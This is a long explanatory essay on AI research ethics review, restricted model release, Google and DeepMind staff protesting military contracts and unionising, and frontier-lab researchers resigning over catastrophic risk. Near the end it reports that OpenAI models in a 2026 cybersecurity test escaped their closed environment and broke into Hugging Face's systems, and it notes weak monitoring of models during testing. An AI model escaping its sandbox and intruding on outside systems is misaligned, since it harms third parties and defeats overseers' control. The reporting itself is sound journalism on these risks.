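The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy consumption in detail, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. OpenAI had people whose main job on the project was to study these questions. Most authors had no such help, and in a small survey the large majority said they spent less than two hours on their statements. Ashurst and colleagues thought the process encouraged people to do the minimum, because the statements did not have to meet any particular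 standard.

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the separate statement, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It introduced a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether their paper discusses potential harm to society. In new ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) also asked authors to consider whether their data identified individuals or contained bias against particular groups. By 2023 these guidelines had developed into a code of ethics, under which researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to rules before they get access. OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-2 partners, but the code leaves researchers to judge which models are risky enough to need safeguards.

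### Who can reject a paper

Since 2020 NeurIPS has also had a separate ethics review. The technical reviewers, who judge whether a paper is sound, can flag one that raises ethical concerns. In 2022, according to NeurIPS, software then assigned the paper to ethics reviewers with relevant expertise. Their comments went to the authors and the technical reviewers, who could discuss them. The ethics reviewers only advise. NeurIPS said after its 2021 conference that the heads of ethics review and the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, had made the final decision in serious cases.

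Ethics reviews rarely lead to rejection. In 2020, 13 papers received an ethics review. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as a fuller discussion of risks or the removal of a dataset. In 2021 it rejected one paper on ethical grounds, for a total of five out of more than 18,000 submissions over the two years.

Reviewers now flag far more papers than in 2020. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*, Chen, Mackey and Poland counted 502 flagged papers in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions, up from 474 the year before. Nearly 400 people volunteered to review them. A flag usually leads to advice or a revision, and many flags are mistaken. The organisers have generally treated the process as a way to educate authors, and *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes it as "educational, not prohibitive".

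The subjects of the reviews also limit what they can do about dangerous research. In 2022 NeurIPS listed seven kinds of expertise for reviewers, including privacy, bias, legal compliance and plagiarism. Only one, inappropriate potential applications, was mainly about what other people might do with the results. It is also much harder for a reviewer to judge whether a more capable model is too dangerous to publish than to check whether researchers got consent for their data.

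Even rejecting a paper does not keep its method secret, because machine learning researchers routinely post their papers online before a conference has reviewed them and can leave them there after a rejection. The authors lose only the prestige of a NeurIPS paper, which matters a good deal to a student looking for a job but much less to a company that wants to sell a product.

### What researchers objected to

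Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter in December 2020 how the conference would guard against ideological bias, and since when it had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". His question about bias was fair, because the ethics reviewers had no agreed standard for what made a paper unacceptable. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that critics like him would not admit that they lacked training in qualitative research.

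Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind who led the 2020 ethics review, thought a seriously troubling paper would probably have got through that year without a review process. He also disputed that most researchers were hostile to review, saying many seemed relieved to discuss a problem that had been troubling them privately. A survey of researchers likewise found that most supported checking work for harm before publication.

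Other authors objected to having to guess at the consequences of their work. One respondent to a survey about the impact statements wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." It is hard to predict what people will do with a new optimisation method, and requiring a prediction can make it a formality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which supported the statements, warned that they might become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to consider the consequences before starting a project.

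Conferences review papers after the research is finished. NAACL, a conference on language technology, tried ethics review in 2021. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, its organisers called the review valuable but "very difficult to execute well" and concluded that as much of it as possible should happen before papers are submitted. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) proposes an earlier check. Stanford University tried it by requiring researchers to discuss a project's risks with a panel before they could receive money from one of its AI grant programmes. This requirement resembles the NIH's conditions for research on recombinant DNA, and likewise doesn't cover work that a company funds itself.

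In February 2020, during the argument about impact statements, Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. He had developed YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in images. Other developers published a fourth version that April.

### Can society install a patch?

People who thought OpenAI should publish GPT-2 often borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps get it fixed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) doubted that this argument carries over to AI research. They pointed out that publication can help both attackers and defenders, and asked what determines which side gains more.

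Publishing helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if it brings more people to work on a defence, if an effective defence exists, and if that defence can easily reach everyone who needs it. These conditions often favour publication in software, where an attacker may already know about a flaw, a vendor can usually write a patch, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers.

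AI research often exposes a weakness in people or institutions rather than in software. For example, a published method for imitating any voice from a short recording can be used for fraud because people trust a familiar voice on the telephone. No vendor is responsible for that habit, and no update can remove it. Banks can change their procedures and families can agree on a password, but this takes years, and many people will never hear about these precautions. If a government uses a new method to watch its critics, they may have no power to change anything.

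Shevlane and Dafoe thought the balance would differ from case to case, and they did not conclude that researchers should keep their work secret. They wanted AI researchers to study several other fields besides computer security before settling on a policy. Their argument undermines the assumption that openness is safe by default, but it also casts doubt on staged release. OpenAI hoped that releasing GPT-2 in stages over nine months would give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. Nine months was far too short if social habits change as slowly as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest.

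The contrast is weaker for some recent models, because the feared harms include attacks on software. When an AI model can find security flaws, a developer can give it first to the people who maintain the software, and their patches will protect everyone else. This works only if maintainers can patch flaws quickly enough, and in 2026 they fell far behind in patching those that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview.

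### Who decides on release in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

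Both cases look like GPT-2's staged release, with trusted users getting access first and a wider release later if things go well. But researchers outside the companies now have much less influence over the decision. OpenAI published GPT-3 as a NeurIPS paper, which reviewers could in principle have flagged. For GPT-4, in 2023, it published its own technical report, which left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both safety and "the competitive landscape" as reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, because keeping a method secret withholds it from both criminals and competitors.

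A company also chooses who gets early access, and a tester who publishes embarrassing results may worry about being left out next time. Researchers at Stanford suggested in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, so that auditors would not depend on the developer's goodwill. The developers of Mythos Preview and Astra chose the early users themselves.

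Restricted release in 2026 is therefore mostly company policy. A professional norm would apply to researchers wherever they worked, even if their employer changed its policy. An OpenAI engineer who thinks Astra's cyber functions should stay restricted has no authority to require it, and the company can rewrite its safety framework without the profession's approval. Other developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and their researchers do not lose a licence or professional membership for helping.

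The policies still reflect some shared expectation. Two rivals restricted access to the same kind of ability within a few months of each other, although no general law specified who should get access. Each would probably have faced fierce criticism from researchers if it had released everything at once. In 2019, much of the criticism was aimed at restriction instead, and OpenAI had to defend withholding anything.

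## Google and DeepMind staff who refuse military work

Google employees have protested against military contracts since 2018 by signing petitions, turning down assignments, occupying offices and resigning. Some London staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now want a trade union to win them a right to refuse military work. The protesters mostly object to what armed forces might do with AI that works as intended, whereas the geneticists in 1974 and the engineers at Thiokol feared an accident. But a researcher who refused work on safety grounds would face the same employers and much the same law.

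### What researchers said they would refuse

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about military work in autumn 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. The sample may also have missed researchers who build products, whom a company would need to adapt a model for an army.

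Respondents rated how far they trusted organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies. Respondents had little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked, but the American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy organisations in a similar survey in 2018. An American researcher who refuses military work may therefore get more sympathy from colleagues than from the public.

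Most respondents, 59%, agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful research before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues also found that 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described its methods for GPT-2 but initially withheld the full model.

Each respondent also gave an opinion on two of three military uses of AI. The most unpopular was lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person making each decision.

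| Work for the military or intelligence agencies | Average view (−2 strongly oppose, +2 strongly support) | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | +0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

Of the respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. That 42% made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% of all respondents opposed the work and about 55% would avoid the project. If the whole field behaved that way, an employer could still staff any project that needed less than 45% of the field.

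Fewer people would probably refuse in practice. Someone ticking a box marked "resign or threaten to resign" risks nothing, and the option includes people who would threaten to resign but then stay. People who cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply. If nobody who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, the share falls from 31% to about 5%.

The answers also date from before ChatGPT and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. Of these, 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, close to the 68% in 2019, but Grace and colleagues did not ask what anyone would refuse to do. Google's staff have had to decide several times whether to refuse military work.

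### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Many of its employees found out in early 2018, and more than 3,000 signed a petition asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war. Google replied that the software only flagged images for a person to examine and was not for offensive use. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract, which ended in March 2019.

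The protest succeeded at Google, but the work moved elsewhere, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, became one of Maven's main contractors. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in its war with Iran. Google gave up little immediate income, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, but managers had hoped it would lead to much more.

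A smaller group at Google refused a specific assignment in 2018 and kept their jobs. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a feature that separates a customer's computers from all other networks. Google needed it to win secret military work, but a senior executive postponed it after they refused. The engineers could delay it because they were influential and hard to overrule. Google later built an isolated version of its cloud, and in 2024 it announced that US agencies had approved it for top secret work.

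Within a week of announcing its withdrawal from Maven, Google published AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Employees who opposed it feared that the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians.

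The public knows only part of what Israel does with these services. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reviews the evidence. An Israeli procurement document names two state-owned arms makers among the bodies that must normally buy any cloud services from Google or Amazon. In 2024 TIME saw an unsigned draft contract under which Google would help the defence ministry expand its access to Google Cloud. But TIME wrote that there was no evidence of the ministry using Google's technology to choose targets.

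On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protests, puts the total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings. Some of the workers replied that many of those fired had not entered the offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, but HR NEWS found no public report of an outcome.

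American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Political advocacy can qualify only when it relates to their interests as employees. That connection is harder to show for a protest about a customer's conduct in a war than for one about pay or dangerous machinery. The protests did not end Google's part in Nimbus or move the work to another company.

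In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a post explaining the new principles that democracies should lead in developing AI. They also said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

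Many people in the field hold that view. Google's promise had been company policy, like OpenAI's safety framework, so when Google dropped it, employees who had joined partly because of it had no professional body to appeal to.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon and was willing to continue, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company's leaders made this decision, so no employee had to risk a job over it.

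Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon responded by telling the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was challenging the label in court that May. The order threatened Anthropic's commercial sales as well as its military contracts, because many companies that sell to the Pentagon also buy AI for their own staff.

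Employees of rival companies tried to stop the Pentagon from going elsewhere. By March, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent*. In the letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they urged the leaders of both companies to stand together and reject the Pentagon's demands.

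This was a sensible way to deal with substitution, because only a few companies can supply a leading AI model. But OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms like those Anthropic had rejected.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over how the company had handled its agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI kept the agreement. She said she was leaving on principle, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

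Anthropic's refusal moved the work to its competitors, though the dispute may have influenced the wording of their contracts. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes terms that reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic had insisted on terms covering both subjects. But the companies reportedly have no right to veto the government's decisions, so the Pentagon largely decides how much oversight is appropriate.

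### Google signs in April 2026

Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google's agreement, announced in April, allows the Defense Department to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against it, about 0.3% of the roughly 190,000 people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 3,000 who signed the Maven petition in 2018 were about 3.5% of a smaller workforce. The comparison is rough because the two petitions circulated in different ways, but Google's leaders faced much less visible opposition this time. They had also just seen the government act against a company that refused.

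Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the decision, saying the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. She added that Google still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the agreement. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that he first campaigned against Google's sales to the US Department of Homeland Security. Officers of the department had shot dead two people in January 2026, whom he describes as peaceful citizens, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the parts of the department involved. His campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from signing a military contract without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.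 He explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he wanted the company's ethical commitments to "hold under pressure".

Turner first went through internal channels, as companies usually ask employees to do. By his account, he made a proposal and the people responsible neglected it until Google had signed. He then wrote publicly that Google had accepted that it could not veto how the government used its models and had agreed to change the models' safety filters at the government's request. He later resigned.

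Turner also accused his superiors of breaking a promise. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout, Turner argues that they should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or resign. He reports that Hassabis says Google's principles have not changed, and replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons. Google could answer that its contract reportedly rules out autonomous weapons without human oversight. That answer would be more convincing if Google could check what the military does on a classified network and stop violations.

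### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday.

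Liguori said that Google was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide, a charge Israel strongly rejects. Google rejects the premise that its technology harms civilians. Liguori said she knew "for sure" that armed forces had used Gemini in war, but acknowledged that she and her colleagues had no exact list of the uses.

She thought most colleagues at DeepMind opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed much more about military work in general. Many accepted the argument that Western countries have to defend themselves against Russia and China. This matches what Zhang's group found in 2019, when respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons but slightly favoured military logistics. A norm against all military work would therefore have less support among researchers than a norm against particular weapons.

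Liguori's research had no direct connection with war, so the Pentagon lost nothing it was using when she left, and she could only hope to influence other people. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that several other employees had publicly said they resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left in October over Google's military work. None of them persuaded Google to withdraw.

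Far fewer staff have publicly resigned than the 2019 survey might suggest. If 31% of 1,000 London staff had resigned or threatened to, that would have been about 310 people. Some may have privately threatened to resign or left without giving a reason. Others may not consider the Pentagon agreement the kind of weapons work the survey asked about, since Google says it opposes autonomous weapons without human oversight.

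### A lifelong ban on criticism

People who resign in protest need to be able to say why. Liguori told the BBC that her contract, in principle, barred her from criticising Google for life. Kirsch published the same clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Some current staff in Britain then found it in their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

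British law already voids any part of such a clause that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report, made in the public interest, of something like a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a worker who calls a lawful military contract immoral may not be making a protected disclosure. The clause could also deter workers from speaking even when a court would protect them.

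After the clause became public, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who left, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment ended. Existing contracts stayed the same, although *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that Google was looking to amend them as well. Two people who resigned won these concessions within weeks, but staff opposition did not change Google's military contracts.

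### The union drive in London

DeepMind employees in London began organising in February 2025, after Google removed the weapons pledge. By May 2026 they had tried petitions and questions at staff meetings. One employee complained to The National that two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, had achieved nothing (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

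That month two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff at DeepMind's London office. CWU members there had voted 98% in favour of the request, but non-members did not take part, so the result gives little idea of opinion across the office. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that staff had held no vote to unionise.

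The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, and to set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to a project. Federal conscience laws already give American clinicians a similar right for certain procedures.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. A spokesperson said on 20 May that the company had turned down their request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but had offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, accused managers of leaving the matter to personnel staff who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking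 exercise". Google said that it had acted in good faith and listened to people both for and against a union.

Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, meet staff and recruit members at its UK offices, Stan (2026) reported on 2 November in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. The agreement is separate from a new law that gives British unions a right to enter workplaces. Google does not have to negotiate with Prospect.

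On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, but the organisers expected it soon. It would cover about 1,000 staff according to WIRED, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope more than half the office will take part.

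### What the union could bargain over

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google may not have to discuss military work with them. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the law requires an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that Google was already making this argument. Google seems to be right about what the law requires, so the organisers would have to persuade or pressure it to discuss anything else.

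They have talked about a "research strike", in which staff would stop doing work likely to significantly improve Gemini and other main products. British law restricts this too. A union that calls a strike has legal protection only if its members have voted for it and the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work.

A 1977 case shows why the demand for a right to refuse could help. Broadcasting staff who opposed apartheid threatened to stop the BBC from sending football's Cup Final to South Africa by satellite. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts.

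The DeepMind organisers are asking for a similar clause, so they have a better legal argument for striking over the right to refuse than for striking to make Google cancel a contract. They could still lose, because judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new contract term.

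### Whether a research strike would work

The organisers believe they would be hard to replace. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind is very worried about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off for years. They have an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports them. Axios reported in August that several leading researchers, including one of Gemini's co-leads, had left for rival laboratories and that a major new version of the model was months late. A long strike in London at such a time would be harmful to Google.

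A research strike would affect future models more than the one the Pentagon already has. Systems such as Gemini do need continuous maintenance, as Liguori argued, but Google could probably keep an existing model running with far fewer people than it needs to build the next one. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, whose staff would not be part of the London bargaining unit. A strike would therefore work mainly by making Google fear losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic.

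A right to refuse particular projects would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A doctor can tell when a prison is asking her to help with an execution, but a DeepMind researcher who makes Gemini better at analysing video may be helping hospitals, film-makers and drone operators at once, and has no separate military assignment to decline. The right would protect someone asked to adapt Gemini for a weapon, but it would help much less if she objected to Google selling the ordinary version to an army, unless she could refuse most of her job.

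The right to refuse could still be worth having, because an employee could object without resigning and stay to argue with colleagues and managers. Liguori had been part of the union effort, which lost her when she left. If many people refused the same assignment, managers would also learn how unpopular it was before promising it to a customer.

The organisers think they should act soon, before Google can claim that AI can do their jobs. They hope that staff at other laboratories in Britain will follow their example. One organiser told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seemed more worried about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, but thought that worry might be enough to start a union movement there too.

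## Laboratory staff who think frontier AI is unsafe

Some researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI, believe the models they build could kill everyone. They worry about the product itself, so they have more trouble finding one part of the job to refuse than the DeepMind staff who want a union, who object mainly to certain customers.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on getting models to do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Both assumed there would be no stronger regulation or agreed slowdown.

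Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two fears that reinforce each other. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do so much of the design of their successors that people can no longer follow it. Both fears became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Hugging Face detected the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

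### People who resigned

Jan Leike helped lead an OpenAI team that was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month to do similar work. Both companies continued to build more capable models.

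Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left a few weeks earlier. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their stake in the company. Kokotajlo refused, although his stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his stake and released other former employees from the promise. Like Google in 2026, OpenAI loosened its limits on what people could say after leaving but continued the work they had objected to.

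Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Later that month, Anthropic weakened its main safety promise.

Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. On 8 September 2026 he left Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic employees must stay six months before their equity vests and that he left after four. He still had equity in OpenAI.

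Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He wanted companies to coordinate and thought a temporary pause in making models more capable might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

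None of these four resignations is known to have stopped a training run or a release. Kokotajlo's resignation led OpenAI to change its contracts, and Coxon's made it easier for his former colleagues to speak. Connor Leahy, who built a copy of GPT-2 as a student and now lobbies for AI regulation, said that for years people had been scared of seeming too alarmist.

### What the two letters asked for

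In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism.
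- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

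The signatories wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared came from activity that was not yet illegal. They did not ask any company to delay a model. OpenAI had already dropped the agreements covered by the first principle.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, including ways to check that every company had slowed down.

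The letter's signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and NDTV both overstate the letter by describing it as a call for a slowdown. Like the Asilomar AI principles of 2017, the letter named no work for its signatories to postpone.

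The letter is also weak evidence of staff putting pressure on their employers, because many of the employers agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement of support in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore carried little risk for most people, though 267 still signed anonymously.

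### Organising and refusing inside the companies

After Coxon resigned, staff at several companies used office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do. Some urged top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished.

The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its founders want stronger safeguards and hope to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who had not resigned to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition could help with a problem Luegenbiehl and Davis identified in engineering, where an objector needs to know that her colleagues would object too. But it has no known membership figures and no published list of work its members would refuse.

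There seems to be no publicly documented case of a researcher at a frontier developer refusing a particular training run or release because of catastrophic risk and keeping the job. Coxon came closest when he arranged to move from pretraining to safety research a week before he left Anthropic, but he is not known to have turned down an assignment. The nine Google engineers who declined to build an air gap in 2018 kept their jobs, but they objected to military work.

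Such refusals may still happen in private. A manager who gives the task to someone else has no reason to announce it, and the public learned of McDonald's refusal to sign for the *Challenger* launch only because of the inquiry. But a norm of refusing can spread only if other employees know that refusing is possible, and they cannot learn this from a private refusal.

OpenAI's employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs after disputes over safety. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that it is hard to prove such a dismissal is retaliation.

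Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. He said OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she could still read because it had never removed access she once needed for work.

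OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network whose report KJZZ published, that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked their personal phones and found they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with a researcher then at Redwood. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to explain what the three had shared and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

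The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to control what its employees send to outsiders, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what was sent. But safety researchers have to talk to outside evaluators to do their jobs. If they don't know which conversations could get them fired, many will talk to evaluators less.

### Reasons for staying

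Safety researchers often argue that they need access to the newest models. NDTV compares AI safety to spaceflight, which engineers can study from the ground but cannot really test there. The substitution condition from the beginning of this comparison, that a project stops only when too few qualified people are willing to do it, partly supports the researchers. A company can usually carry out a training run without its safety researchers, so if they all left, the run would go ahead with fewer people looking for dangers.

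This reason for staying assumes that managers listen. According to the House Democrats' letter, which relies on the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but he left because the pace of work made that almost impossible, Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports. The argument about access also applies less to researchers like Coxon, who work on making models more capable.

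Other people stay because they think a replacement would care less about safety. If the company can easily find someone else, staying changes only the decisions that the replacement would have made differently. That effect could be large for someone who judges whether a model is safe to release, but tiny for someone who keeps the computers running. If the person is hard to replace, resigning would slow the work, so someone who wants it slowed has less reason to stay.

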